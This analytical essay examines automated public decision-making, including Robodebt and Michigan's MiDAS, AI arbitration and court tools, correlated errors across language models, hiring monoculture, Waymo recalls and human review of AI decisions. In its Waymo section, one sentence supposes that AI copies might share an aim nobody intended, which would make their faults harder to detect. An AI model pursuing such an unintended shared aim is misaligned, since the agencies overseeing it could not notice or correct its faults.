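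Michigan later reviewed 62,784 fraud findings that nobody had appealed. *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (Michigan Talent Investment Agency, 2017) gives the results.

| Who made the finding | Findings reviewed | Share reversed | Approximate number reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer alone | 40,195 | 85% | 34,000 |
| Computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% | 10,000 |

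The state reversed findings that involved staff about half as often as those that didn't. This doesn't prove that investigators would have halved the errors in the other cases, because the two groups of cases may have differed. The investigators weren't reliable either. Nearly half of the findings they worked on failed the review, perhaps partly because each case was already under suspicion of fraud when it reached them.

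The 93 per cent error rate that many accounts give for MiDAS doesn't describe all the findings. According to the AI Incident Database, it comes from an earlier review of about 22,000 cases that the computer had decided alone.

In most of the reversed cases, the claimant had been overpaid but hadn't meant to cheat. The data matching had often identified the overpayment correctly, and the mistake was to call it fraud. In other cases, an employer had reported wages for a whole quarter, and the agency later found that the claimant hadn't earned them in the weeks when she claimed benefits. That second mistake closely resembles the one in Robodebt.

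Appeals settled only 4,955 of the fraud cases from this period, or about 7 per cent. One reason is that the agency had not properly notified people it accused in 2014, so they couldn't appeal in time, according to the state auditor's findings reported in Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017). Even so, judges couldn't keep up, and the backlog of appeals, which probably included many disputes unrelated to fraud, peaked at more than 26,000 in April 2015 (FOX 17, *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed*, 2016). Claimants who sued waited nearly nine years for a $20 million settlement (University of Michigan, 2024).

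### What automation itself added

The main fault in Australia's Robodebt scheme was the averaging rule. If officials had applied it by hand, most of the debts they calculated would have been just as wrong. A few officials might have made an exception for an obviously seasonal worker, but the software couldn't, because it had "no ability to move outside of specific and defined action", according to the royal commission, quoted in iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*.

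An unlawful rule can affect millions of people without mass data matching. From the early 1990s to 2020, Australia's welfare agency used a method called income apportionment, which estimated fortnightly earnings from individual payslips when their dates didn't match the reporting periods. The University of Sydney's *The ghost of Robodebt* (2025) reports that the agency calculated more than 5.3 million debts this way, affecting almost three million people. Robodebt affected about a seventh as many, though over a much shorter period.

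The median apportionment debt was only $330, and few people will research the law to avoid paying that, which helps explain why the practice lasted almost 30 years. Robodebt's larger demands gave people more reason to fight, although the Federal Court thought a class action would have been unlikely without a law firm that agreed to be paid only if it won. Robodebt's debts were also easier to undo, because they shared one faulty step and the government could cancel them together. It must recalculate the apportionment debts individually. It assigned 150 public servants to that problem in late 2024, but finalised only 83 cases in one five-month period.

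Removing safeguards caused separate harm. In LSJ's *Crude, cruel and unlawful*, law clinic director Joel Townsend says that Robodebt effectively made recipients disprove a debt, when the agency should have had to prove it. Both systems also reopened old cases, with Robodebt going back to the 2010–11 tax year and MiDAS to 2007, according to Government Technology. Many people no longer had the records they needed to defend themselves. The Australian government could have used software to find mismatches and still required an official to obtain payslips before claiming a debt. AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* (2023) quotes the royal commission's finding that, in the scheme's online phase, no person meaningfully reviewed the debts before notices went out.

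Automation mainly increased the volume of cases. Before Robodebt, the government made about 20,000 interventions a year, according to Sydney Criminal Lawyers' *Government to Pay $1.8 Billion Over Illegal Robodebt Extortion Scheme*. At that rate it would have made fewer than 90,000 while the scheme lasted, but 433,000 people received unlawful demands. The comparison is rough because an intervention isn't the same as a debt.

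Michigan made over 26,000 findings of fraud in 2014, more than five times the yearly average, so a normal year had about 5,000. Even if all 5,000 had been wrong, the old process would have produced far fewer false accusations than MiDAS did, since the state reversed about 44,000 MiDAS findings from just 22 months.

These cases suggest that added capacity is more valuable for some decisions than for others. A disability claimant suffers while her claim waits, whereas a staff shortage can spare an innocent person an accusation of fraud. In both places, a shortage of staff had limited how many people the government could pursue. The public presumably lost some money to overpayments, but the limit also protected people from bad rules. The agencies also had a financial reason to remove the limit. Michigan's penalty fund grew from $3 million to more than $69 million in about a year, according to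 the Wisconsin Law Review, and the state laid off many of its staff. An agency should therefore demand stronger evidence before automating accusations that bring it money than before automating decisions on claims people submit.

### The case for automating small disputes

For many small disputes, the realistic alternative to a machine is no decision at all. Suppose a company owes 1,000 customers $500 each, but suing would cost each of them $1,000 in fees and time, so nobody sues. An automated service might make more mistakes per case than a court. But if all 1,000 customers used one that charged $20 and wrongly rejected 15 per cent of valid claims, 850 of them would get their money.

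Such a service also lacks some features that made Robodebt dangerous. The customer starts the case herself, she can't lose much, and the service doesn't keep what the loser pays. It still needs a way to find out whether the 150 customers it wrongly rejects have something in common, such as a type of receipt it can't read.

The American Arbitration Association, a large non-profit provider of private arbitration, introduced an AI arbitrator in November 2025 for construction disputes that the parties argue on documents alone. A human arbitrator reviews each draft award before it takes effect, which limits both the risk and the saving.

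A start-up called Fortuna Arbitration wants to automate the whole arbitration process with a product named Arbitrus. Gandall, Kieffaber and McLaren (2025), two of whom run the company, claim in *We Built Judge.ai. And You Should Buy It* that Arbitrus performs as well as human arbitrators and cuts the cost of a dispute from $100,000 to $10,000. They tested it on 100 hypothetical disputes and found no hallucinations, no incomplete answers and two poorly grounded sources, but these checks don't establish whether its decisions were correct.

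The saving is also less certain for smaller disputes. In Gandall and colleagues' example, an efficient human arbitrator spends 21 hours on a dispute worth less than $75,000 and charges $500 an hour, or $10,500 in total. A flat fee of $10,000 would barely improve on that, although they say Arbitrus could do the job for half. Even half would be far too much for a customer with a $500 claim. When a consumer contract requires arbitration, the company usually chooses the provider and may send it hundreds of disputes, while each customer appears once. A provider that wants to keep the company's business has a reason to favour it, whether people or machines decide the cases.

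### Courts in Brazil and China

Brazilian courts use AI to work faster but leave the decisions to judges. Rio de Janeiro's state court has a system that drafts decisions from the case file. A national rule from March 2025 allows such drafting if a person reviews the result, but forbids judges from asking AI how to decide a case. Drafting tools can save a judge hours of writing, but she still has to check the drafts, and the time this takes now limits how many cases she can decide properly.

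The most detailed results concern Athos, a system that Brazil's Superior Court of Justice uses to group appeals that raise the same legal question, so that one ruling can settle them. By mid-2021, litigants and lower courts had resolved more than 350,000 cases without sending them to the Superior Court, and the federal government's appeals to the court had fallen by 11.2 per cent from the same period a year earlier. Ferrari and colleagues credit Athos with helping to reduce caseloads, but these are comparisons over time during the pandemic, so other changes may explain part of the fall. The 350,000 cases equal about 0.4 per cent of the active cases in 2023.

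Grouping appeals lets one human ruling affect many cases at once, as software does, so a bad precedent will produce a bad result in every case in the group. But judges can spend much more time on one important question than on each of thousands of nearly identical files, and many lawyers will have a reason to look for mistakes in their answer.

Courts can also shorten a queue without involving a machine in decisions. During the pandemic, many Brazilians went to court after the government refused them emergency aid, often because of problems with their documents. The federal court in Espírito Santo set up a WhatsApp assistant to explain who qualified. According to Ferrari and colleagues, the assistant reduced unnecessary claims and guided people with valid ones.

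China's courts have adopted AI more widely. A national system finds similar past cases and drafts judgments, and some local courts offer "robojudges" and self-service mediation. The case for these tools may be strongest in remote counties, where courts are so short of resources that the alternative could be a long wait or a hurried judgment. But wide use doesn't show that judgments have improved. A bad habit in one county court normally harms only the people whose cases are heard there, while a fault in the national system could affect cases in more than 3,000 local courts.

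## Independent errors and shared errors

An appeal helps only if the reviewer doesn't repeat the original mistake. If one official misreads a doctor's letter, a second official who reads it afresh will often get it right, but a second copy of an AI system will probably repeat the first copy's misreading. *Failure correlation* is the degree to which deciders, or repeated decisions by one decider, go wrong in the same cases. Error rates don't measure this, so an agency that compares only error rates may choose the decider whose mistakes are hardest to correct.

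### How shared errors can reverse a ranking

Suppose everyone who gets a wrong decision appeals, nobody else does, and a mistake survives only if the reviewer makes it too. Let *p* be the chance that either decider gets a case wrong, and *r* the correlation between their mistakes. If *r* is 0, the reviewer is no more likely to err in the cases that the first decider got wrong than in any others. If *r* is 1, the two err in exactly the same cases. The share of all cases that are still wrong after the appeal is

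*p*² + *r* × *p*(1 − *p*)

The first term is the chance that two independent mistakes coincide. The second is the extra overlap from shared causes. When *r* is 1, the expression equals *p*, so appeals correct no errors.

| First decider and reviewer | Error rate of each | Correlation | Wrong at first, per 10,000 cases | Wrong after appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two officials | 10% | 0.1 | 1,000 | 190 (1.9%) |
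| Two copies of an AI system | 6% | 0.8 | 600 | 487 (4.9%) |

The AI system is more accurate than the officials, but it leaves about two and a half times as many people with a wrong decision. It would leave fewer than the officials do only if the correlation between its copies' errors were below about 0.27.

Two things could still favour the AI system. Mistakes corrected on appeal do some harm before they are corrected, and the officials make 810 of these against the system's 113. If a corrected mistake is more than about 43 per cent as bad as a permanent one, the AI system does less harm overall. The example also assumes that people who were rightly refused don't appeal, but independent review would give their claims a fresh chance too. If 1,000 of these people appealed and the same error rates applied, the second official would wrongly grant about 90 of their claims and the second copy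 about 12.

### The same average with worse years

Correlation also makes mistakes bunch together. If the agency makes 10,000 decisions a year and each has a 5 per cent chance of being wrong, it should expect 500 mistakes in an average year, whether or not the mistakes are connected. But the standard deviation, which measures how far a typical year strays from the average, is

√( *n* × *p*(1 − *p*) × [1 + (*n* − 1)*r*] )

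where *n* is the number of decisions. If the mistakes are independent, this is about 22, so most years will bring between 478 and 522 mistakes. If every pair of decisions has a correlation of just 0.1, it is about 690. Such a small correlation matters so much because 10,000 decisions form about 50 million pairs.

These figures could describe a system that makes about 270 mistakes in nine years out of ten and about 2,570 in the tenth, perhaps because a hospital has introduced a form that it misreads. If each mistake does the same harm, the expected loss is the same as with independent mistakes. But if the tribunal can correct 600 mistakes a year, it can deal with every independent mistake, whereas the bad year will leave nearly 2,000 people waiting. On the other hand, 2,000 mistakes with one cause are easier to notice than 2,000 unrelated ones, and the agency may be able to correct them all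 together.

### Whether different models make different mistakes

Buying its AI reviewer from a different company may not help the agency much. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 language models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on average, compared with 33 per cent if they had chosen at random among the three wrong answers. Among 349 models on another set of questions, the figures were 42 and 13 per cent. Models from the same company chose the same wrong answer more often, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. A second model may therefore become less useful for catching the remaining mistakes as models improve.

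Kim and colleagues also found that a model is biased when it grades other models. It marks a wrong answer as right whenever it would have given the same answer, so it overrates models that are less accurate than it is.

Majority voting doesn't solve the problem of shared errors. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that failed a legal question picked the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4 per cent of the questions, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3 per cent, less than the best single model's 90.5 per cent.

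These agreement figures can't serve as *r* in the formula. They measure whether two models choose the same wrong answer once both have failed, but a decision to grant or refuse has only one wrong answer. The agency needs to know how often two models fail on the same claims. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) comes closer to this, because it measures whether copies of a model get the same forecasting questions wrong. The average correlation was 0.68, with 0.59 for Llama models and 0.83 for Mistral ones. A group of *N* forecasters with correlation *r* is worth about

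*N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)*r*)

independent ones, so ten copies were worth about 1.4. A market of ten copies was right 67.6 per cent of the time and a single copy 70.2 per cent, a difference well within the margin of error. With a correlation of 0.68 instead of 0.8, the two AI copies in the welfare example would still leave 4.2 per cent of cases wrong.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) tested three older models from different companies (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) on 568 forecasting questions. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. Spiro compares this with 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters, a range taken from earlier research on different questions.

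The 0.77 correlation probably overstates how many avoidable mistakes the models share. Spiro defines an error as the forecast probability minus the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Two forecasters who both give a coin a 50 per cent chance of landing heads will have identical errors on every toss, although neither has made a mistake. Some of the correlation must come from events that nobody could have predicted.

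### Errors that people share

Officials attend the same courses, grow up in the same culture and follow the same manual, so their mistakes aren't independent either. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) cites research showing that hiring managers tend to overrate attractive candidates and underrate those with foreign accents. A candidate interviewed by a second manager will probably meet the same prejudice. Shared rules can make errors even more alike. If the manual contains a mistake like Robodebt's averaging rule, every official who follows it will go wrong in the same cases, including the one who hears the appeal.

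Some of the errors that models share may have come from people. Spiro compared the models with forecasters on Metaculus, checking whether each group tended to overestimate the chance of events in areas such as technology and health. On questions resolved before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and so before many people could have consulted a language model, the two groups' biases had a correlation of 0.87. Spiro concludes that the models picked up human biases from their training data. This is plausible but uncertain, because the comparison covers only five subject areas and the result narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance.

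People could also pick up errors from the models. Spiro looked for this in 179 questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's launch. The human forecasts moved towards the models' answers, but only about as much as they would if people were learning the truth. The test was weak, with about a 23 per cent chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated. Metaculus forecasters were also far more accurate than the models, so they had little reason to copy them, though a tired official might have more.

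In the welfare example, the two officials leave fewer wrong decisions than the two AI copies as long as the correlation between the officials' errors is below about 0.43. The agency could measure this correlation by giving two officials the same 1,000 claims from the sample that independent doctors have assessed, without letting either see the other's answers. If each makes 100 mistakes, about ten will coincide by chance. If 55 coincide, the correlation is 0.5, and the agency should run the same test on its AI systems before assuming that human appeals are safer.

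### One algorithm for a whole market

*Algorithmic monoculture* occurs when many organisations rely on the same or very similar algorithms. The name comes from farming, where one disease can ruin a whole region's harvest if every field contains the same crop. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) showed that monoculture can do harm even when nothing unusual happens.

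In their model, two firms each want to hire one person. Each firm ranks the applicants using either its own recruiter or an algorithm available to both firms. The firms then choose in random order, and each hires the highest-ranked applicant on its list who is still available. The algorithm is more accurate than either recruiter, but the recruiters make mistakes independently of each other.

Suppose, for example, that only one of three applicants is suitable. Each recruiter ranks her first 60 per cent of the time, second 20 per cent and third 20 per cent. The algorithm ranks her first 70 per cent of the time, second 15 per cent and third 15 per cent. The table gives the chance that a firm hires her.

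| The firm uses | Rival uses its recruiter | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Its recruiter | 44% | 40.5% |
| The algorithm | 50.5% | 42.5% |

Each firm does better with the algorithm whatever its rival does, so both adopt it. Each then has a 42.5 per cent chance of hiring the suitable applicant, compared with 44 per cent if both had kept their recruiters. The chance that one of them hires her falls from 88 to 85 per cent. If the algorithm wrongly ranks someone else first, the firm that chooses second has to use the same mistaken list, whereas a second recruiter would judge the applicants independently.

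Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that this can happen at any level of human accuracy, under two conditions. First, when two independent rankings put different people first, the top choice on either list must be better on average than the second choice on that list. Second, the firm that chooses later must do better if the firm before it used a less accurate ranking. When both conditions hold, there is always some more accurate algorithm that both firms will adopt, even though they would hire better people in total if neither did.

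The theorem doesn't imply that every shared algorithm has this effect. If the algorithm in the example ranked the suitable applicant first more than 76 per cent of the time, the firms would do better by sharing it. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates the greatest possible loss in a related hiring market and concludes that monoculture doesn't seem to pose a grave risk there. Hedden and Raghavan describe a similar result, in which the best possible outcome is at most twice as good as the outcome when firms choose for themselves. Losing half the value would be serious, but they say the loss can be much smaller outside contrived cases.

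### Applicants whom every employer rejects

The best evidence from real decisions is in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026), which uses the records of pymetrics, a company that screened job applicants for 156 employers. The records cover about 4.2 million applications from 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions between December 2018 and December 2022.

Applicants played 12 or 16 online games meant to measure traits such as processing speed and willingness to take risks. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish at least 50 of the client's current employees in the role from random people in its database. On average, the models didn't recommend 41.8 per cent of applications, and employers were unlikely to consider those applicants further. Some employers shared the same model, but few people applied to two such employers. The more common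 link was that pymetrics stored each person's game results for 330 days and reused them for other positions.

Of the people who applied to four positions, 10 per cent received no recommendation, as did 4 per cent of those who applied to ten. If every position independently rejected 41.8 per cent of its applicants, these figures would be about 3 per cent and less than 0.02 per cent. This calculation is rough because some positions were more selective than others, but Bommasani and colleagues allowed for that and still found that rejection everywhere was more common than chance would predict, whatever the number of applications. The result for ten positions comes from only 522 people, about 21 of whom were rejected everywhere, whereas nearly 36,000 people applied to exactly four.

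Since the models still existed, Bommasani and colleagues could also test what would have happened if people had applied elsewhere. They ran 939 applicants through 495 models, and every applicant received at least 52 recommendations. But when the researchers limited each person to positions connected with her actual applications, she needed 25 applications to reduce her risk of being rejected everywhere to below 0.1 per cent, compared with 10 if the models had decided independently.

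Shared screening can also hide discrimination. American regulators may investigate hiring for a job if one group's success rate is less than four-fifths of the most successful group's. The combined pymetrics figures pass this test: 52.5 per cent of Black applicants' applications were recommended, compared with 58.3 per cent of white applicants'. But about 11 per cent of positions failed it for Black applicants when each position was tested separately, and those positions received about 26 per cent of Black applicants' applications.

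For comparison, Bommasani and colleagues reanalysed an earlier study by Patrick Kline and two other economists, who sent 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large American companies. The employers ignored about three-quarters of them. If employers had decided independently, 6.4 per cent of the 124 fictitious applicants with ten applications each would have been rejected everywhere, but only 3.2 per cent were. Across all numbers of applications per applicant, the results were close to what independent decisions would produce.

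Bommasani and colleagues suggest that the extra overlap may be distinctive of centralised algorithmic screening. The contrast is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because Kline and colleagues designed their fictitious applicants to be about equally appealing. Real applicants differ in ability, so even independent employers would tend to reject the same weak ones. Bommasani and colleagues had no measure of ability and acknowledge that they can't tell whether the people every model rejected would have done the jobs well.

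Someone who sent ten applications was about as likely to be rejected everywhere with pymetrics (4 per cent) as with the employers in the earlier study (3.2 per cent). The pymetrics models rejected a far smaller share of applications, but they tended to reject the same people, which cancelled most of the benefit of the lower rejection rate. An employer could also still reject an applicant who had passed the pymetrics stage.

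*Monocultural Biases* (Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) partly separates correct agreement between models from shared error. Ten language models chose between invented applicants before and after post-training, the stage in which developers turn a raw text predictor into a useful assistant. Post-training made the models better at selecting people for their skills. It also made their decisions more alike, so the share of applicants rejected by all ten rose from 5.6 to 17.3 per cent. Part of that increase is presumably correct agreement about weak applicants. But eight of the ten models also became less favourable to older applicants, and the share rejected by all ten ranged from 12.2 to 21.7 per cent across groups defined by age, race and sex. A firm that tested only its own model would not discover that older applicants face the same bias at other firms.

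### When the number of jobs is fixed

Hedden and Raghavan think critics have exaggerated the dangers of monoculture. (Raghavan helped prove the 2021 theorem.) If 100 people apply for 90 jobs, ten will not get one, whether the employers use one algorithm or 90. Even with 90 algorithms, a person can come second on every list and not get a job. Monoculture changes who goes without a job, but we have no reason to expect it to change the number of people who do by much.

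They apply the same reasoning to whole groups. If each available algorithm ranked some group at the bottom, a single shared one would certainly shut a group out, while a mixture might not. But if no algorithm is that biased, only a mixture could shut out an entire group, and it would do so by coincidence. Like Coglianese and Lai, they think bias may be easier to remove from one shared algorithm.

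Kim and colleagues' simulations support much of this. When 20 firms used language models chosen at random and each interviewed its top quarter of applicants, about 20 per cent of applicants got no interview, compared with 0.3 per cent when the firms chose by lottery. The researchers then gave each firm one job to fill and let applicants take their best offer. If all the firms used the same model, the people who found work got jobs they liked better, because the favoured applicants had several offers to choose from. Sending 30 applications instead of one made a person about twice as likely to find a job when all the firms used one model, and about seven times as likely when they chose by lottery. Having no time to apply widely is therefore less of a disadvantage under monoculture. The firms hired the best people when each used a recent model, even though recent models share more errors than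 a random selection does, so accuracy mattered more than diversity for the quality of hires.

A single algorithm can also recover the benefits of diversity by combining many judgements. Hedden and Raghavan simulated a market with 1,000 candidates in which each firm used its own imperfect estimate of every candidate, all firms used one such estimate, or all firms used the average of everyone's estimates. The average led to the best hires, separate estimates came a close second, and the single estimate was worst. As Hedden and Raghavan recognise, somebody must still produce the separate estimates, but firms that buy an algorithm to avoid paying recruiters won't keep them to improve the average.

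The objection Hedden and Raghavan find most compelling concerns learning. An employer discovers how good an unusual candidate is only by hiring her. If everyone relies on one algorithm and her first few results are unlucky, nobody will hire her again, whereas separate algorithms would give her several chances. They prove a version of this for a simple model in which everyone can choose the same option. Hiring is different, because firms can't all employ the same person and must try others. Even so, separate algorithms learned more than a single ordinary one in their hiring simulations. Pooling all the firms' initial information removed most of the single algorithm's disadvantage. Many online platforms also already try out uncertain options deliberately.

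The argument about fixed numbers doesn't apply to disability benefits. The agency owes the benefit to everyone who qualifies, so if it wrongly refuses one person, nobody else gets her place. Hedden and Raghavan accept that more people succeed under a mixture of algorithms when the passing score is fixed but the number of places isn't. They leave medicine and criminal justice for later work. Their argument would apply better to a housing office with 90 flats and 100 families.

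Combining models also helps only if the models contain different information. In *Monoculture Robust Learning*, Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026) ask whether a developer can train several models on one dataset so that they rarely all fail on the same person. The answer depends on why the models fail. If a mistake comes from randomness in training, another run may produce a model that gets the case right. But if the dataset contains nobody like the person being judged, every run will lack the same evidence, and only more data can help. Suppose one claimant in 1,000 has a rare illness. A random sample of 1,000 past claims will include nobody with the illness about 37 per cent of the time, while a sample of 5,000 will miss it less than 1 per cent of the time. An agency that trains its first decider and its reviewer on the same small set of files may get no protection from the reviewer.

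### A fault in every car

Driverless cars show how a shared fault spreads and how quickly an owner can repair it. In October 2025 the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, opened an investigation after a Waymo car in Georgia failed to stop properly for a school bus with its red lights flashing. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*, Waymo's software could prioritise moving out of other vehicles' way over staying stopped for the bus. Waymo knew of 12 citations for this behaviour between 25 September and 14 November. The NTSB, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, puts the number of affected cars at 3,067. Waymo updated them all between 5 and 17 November, faster than anyone could retrain that many human drivers.

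The repair didn't fully work, and an inadequate repair reaches the whole fleet as quickly as a good one. Waymo believed the update had made its cars better than human drivers around school buses, but Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that the Austin school district told NHTSA of five more incidents in November, after the company said it had updated the software. The NTSB is investigating further incidents from 12 and 14 January 2026.

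The same thing may have happened on freeways. In June 2026 Waymo recalled more than 3,800 cars after its cars drove into highway construction zones at least 13 times, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Waymo pulls nearly 3,900 robotaxis* (2026). Five months later it recalled all 4,488 of its cars because some had entered closed freeway lanes and some had failed to stay stopped for police hand signals (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* adds that California had barred the cars from state freeways days earlier, and that Waymo was still developing a fix for the closed-lane fault. Waymo said it knew of no collisions or injuries from that fault.

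Waymo's record is still evidence of safety despite these faults. The company's figure of 82 per cent fewer injury crashes already includes any injuries that shared faults caused on the streets it covers, but it leaves out motorways, where the closed-lane fault occurred. The figure is also weaker evidence about rare disasters than 271 million miles might suggest. The cars all run copies of one driver, and their miles don't show how it would handle a kind of road sign that none of them has encountered.

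Whether shared software does more harm than people deciding separately depends on how many decision-makers have a fault and how long it goes uncorrected. Suppose 1,000 people a year claim disability benefit for epilepsy. If a tenth of the officials misunderstand the rule and refuse all their epileptic claimants, they will wrongly refuse 1,000 people over ten years. An AI system that decides every claim with the same misunderstanding will wrongly refuse 1,000 people in one year. The system is the better choice only if the agency can find and repair its faults within a year.

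Waymo's faults came to light within weeks or months partly because they happened in public, in front of police officers and school bus drivers. Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* points out that Waymo also owns the cars, so it could apply an interim repair to nearly 3,800 of them in spring 2026 without having to notify other owners. The agency would have similar control over its own AI system, but faults would be harder to notice, because a wrongly refused claimant gets the decision privately and nothing about her case looks unusual from outside. Detection would be harder still if all the copies shared an aim that nobody intended. The agency would have to search for shared faults, for example by having doctors check a random sample of refusals for each illness every month. It could also try each update on a small share of claims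 first, so that a bad one did not affect everybody at once.

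## Human and machine together as a third option

An agency that has doctors check its AI system's refusals has combined people and a machine. Each can correct the other, but the combination can still make worse decisions than one of them alone, because an official may follow the system when it is wrong and overrule it when it is right. The agency also has to pay for both the officials and the system. It should treat the combination as another imperfect option, and choose it only if it does less harm than the officials alone and the system alone, by enough to cover any extra cost.

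There are four common designs, and each depends on a different condition.

| Design | In the welfare agency | It can beat both parties alone only if |
|---|---|---|
| The machine advises | An official decides after seeing the system's estimate | Officials follow good advice and reject bad advice |
| A human approves | The system decides, but an official must sign first | Officials overturn wrong decisions far more often than right ones |
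| The machine decides, with appeal to a human | The system's refusal stands unless the claimant objects | Most people with wrong decisions appeal, and the tribunal sees the mistake |
| People and machine divide the cases | The system settles some claims and officials the rest | Somebody can tell in advance which claims suit which decider |

In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined the results of 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023. People with AI did better on average than people alone, but worse than whichever party was better alone. The losses came in tasks that involved making decisions. Combinations tended to do better than either party alone where people were better than the AI, perhaps because people who are good at a task can also tell when advice about it is bad. The experiments tested much weaker AI than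 agencies can buy now. If the pattern still holds, combinations will be less likely to outperform the better party as AI improves.

### Advice for judges in Pakistan

Pakistan has fewer than two judges per 100,000 people, and the trial judges in one large study decided an average of 115 cases a month. In *Courts of Tomorrow*, Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026) describe building and testing a chatbot called JudgeGPT for these judges. (Ferrari and colleagues' paper on Brazil's courts has the same name.) The chatbot uses OpenAI's GPT-4 models and searches about 129,000 Pakistani rulings and statutes for relevant passages.

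The researchers randomly divided 1,559 judges, about half of the country's trial judges, into three groups. The first group, of 1,197 judges, received the chatbot and a course on how to use it. The second, of 180, received the chatbot and a general course on technology and law, and the third, of 182, received only the general course.

Judges who took the course on the chatbot sent it about 212 prompts each, while those who had access to it but took the general course sent about 25. The chatbot course also led judges to use it more for improving and summarising text, where they could easily see a mistake. They used it less for open-ended legal questions, where a model is more likely to invent something and its answer takes longer to check. But in about a fifth of all prompts, judges still asked the chatbot to do the core of their job, such as working out the right decision or writing an opinion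 with little input from them.

Court records count cases by district, not by judge, so the researchers compared districts by the share of judges they had assigned to the first targeted course, in spring 2024. They estimate that a district with the median share, about a fifth, resolved 1,848 more cases a year than it would have without the programme, a rise of 6.3 per cent.

That estimate looks too large for the chatbot alone to explain. If a fifth of the judges produced the whole increase, each of them resolved over 30 per cent more cases, or about 36 extra cases a month, while sending JudgeGPT about five prompts a week. The judges may have learned useful habits from the course or turned to other chatbots, since they also became more likely to report using generative AI often. The true effect may instead be smaller, since the estimate relies on only one year of records after the training.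 It also excludes the judges who had the chatbot without the targeted course, because they started only in 2025.

### What appeal rates leave out

To check whether judges had resolved more cases by deciding them carelessly, Mehmood and colleagues counted appeals to other judges within the trial courts. Appeals per 1,000 resolved cases fell by less than 1 per cent, a change that did not pass their strictest statistical tests.

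This is somewhat reassuring, but appeals are a poor measure of the quality of decisions. An appeal shows that somebody was unhappy with the result and could afford to continue, and people with small stakes seldom appeal, however bad the decision. A chatbot could also make a wrong judgment more persuasive, which would reduce appeals without reducing mistakes. The rate at which higher courts reverse these judges would be more informative, but it may take several years to measure.

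The researchers also had GPT compare opinions each judge wrote before and after the programme. It chose the later opinion about 59 per cent of the time for judges who took the targeted course, and 42 per cent for judges without the chatbot. Two Pakistani lawyers agreed with GPT's choices about 71 per cent of the time, nearly as often as they agreed with each other. So the writing and reasoning probably improved, but a well-written opinion doesn't show whether the judge believed the right witness.

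The trial also had no cases that JudgeGPT decided alone. It suggests that judges with a chatbot and good training get through more work than judges without them, but it can't show that a judge and a chatbot together do better than either would alone.

### Advice that makes no difference

In the Dane County bail experiment, seeing the risk score didn't make the judge significantly more accurate. Ben-Michael and colleagues found that the judge rejected slightly more than 30 per cent of the recommendations. James Greiner, one of the researchers, thinks the formula was too harsh, so the judge was probably right to reject many of them, but ignoring bad advice only makes her as accurate as she would have been without it.

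Good advice can also fail to improve decisions. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) found that showing AI predictions to professional radiologists did not improve their performance on average. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight. They also treated the AI's view and their own as independent evidence, although the two overlapped. Giving the radiologists contextual information that the AI lacked did improve their performance. The researchers conclude that, unless radiologists can unlearn these mistakes, a hospital should usually give each case either to a radiologist or to the AI, and rarely to a radiologist with AI advice.

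### When a person must approve the decision

Suppose the AI system decides 10,000 claims and gets 800 wrong, and an official reviews every decision before it takes effect. She overturns half of the wrong decisions, but also 5 per cent of the 9,200 right ones. She has removed 400 mistakes and added 460, so the agency has paid for a review that increased the number of wrong decisions from 800 to 860.

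If the system is wrong in a share *e* of cases, and the reviewer overturns a share *h* of its wrong decisions and a share *f* of its right ones, review reduces the number of mistakes only when

*h* / *f* > (1 − *e*) / *e*

The more accurate the machine is, the better a human reviewer must be at telling its wrong decisions from its right ones. If the machine errs in 8 per cent of cases, the reviewer must be at least 11.5 times as likely to overturn a wrong decision as a right one to avoid introducing more errors than she corrects. If it errs in 2 per cent of cases, she must be at least 49 times as likely.

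The agency can make her job much easier by choosing what she reviews. Suppose 4,000 of the decisions are refusals, of which 600 are wrong, and 6,000 are grants, of which 200 are wrong. If a wrong refusal is five times as bad as a wrong grant, reviewing refusals helps as long as she is more than about 1.13 times as likely to overturn a wrong one as a right one. For grants, that ratio would have to exceed 145, so the agency should have her review only the refusals.

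People may be especially reluctant to overrule a machine that is too strict. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) gave 1,339 Greek teachers a piece of student work graded five out of ten. A list showed which answers were right, so the teachers could work out that the fair grade was eight in some cases and two in others. The researchers told about half the teachers that a colleague had given the grade and the rest that an AI system had. The teachers then graded the work themselves.

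| Original grade | Average distance from the fair grade, "colleague" | Average distance from the fair grade, "AI" |
|---|---|---|
| Too harsh by 3 points | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| Too lenient by 3 points | 1.9 | 1.8 |

The AI label widened the gap by 0.3 points, or 22 per cent, when the grade was too harsh, after adjustment for differences between the teachers. It made no significant difference when the grade was too lenient. The teachers' answers to later questions suggest that they took harshness as a sign that the machine was competent. If officials do the same, they will tend to miss wrong refusals, which are the mistakes the agency most wants them to catch.

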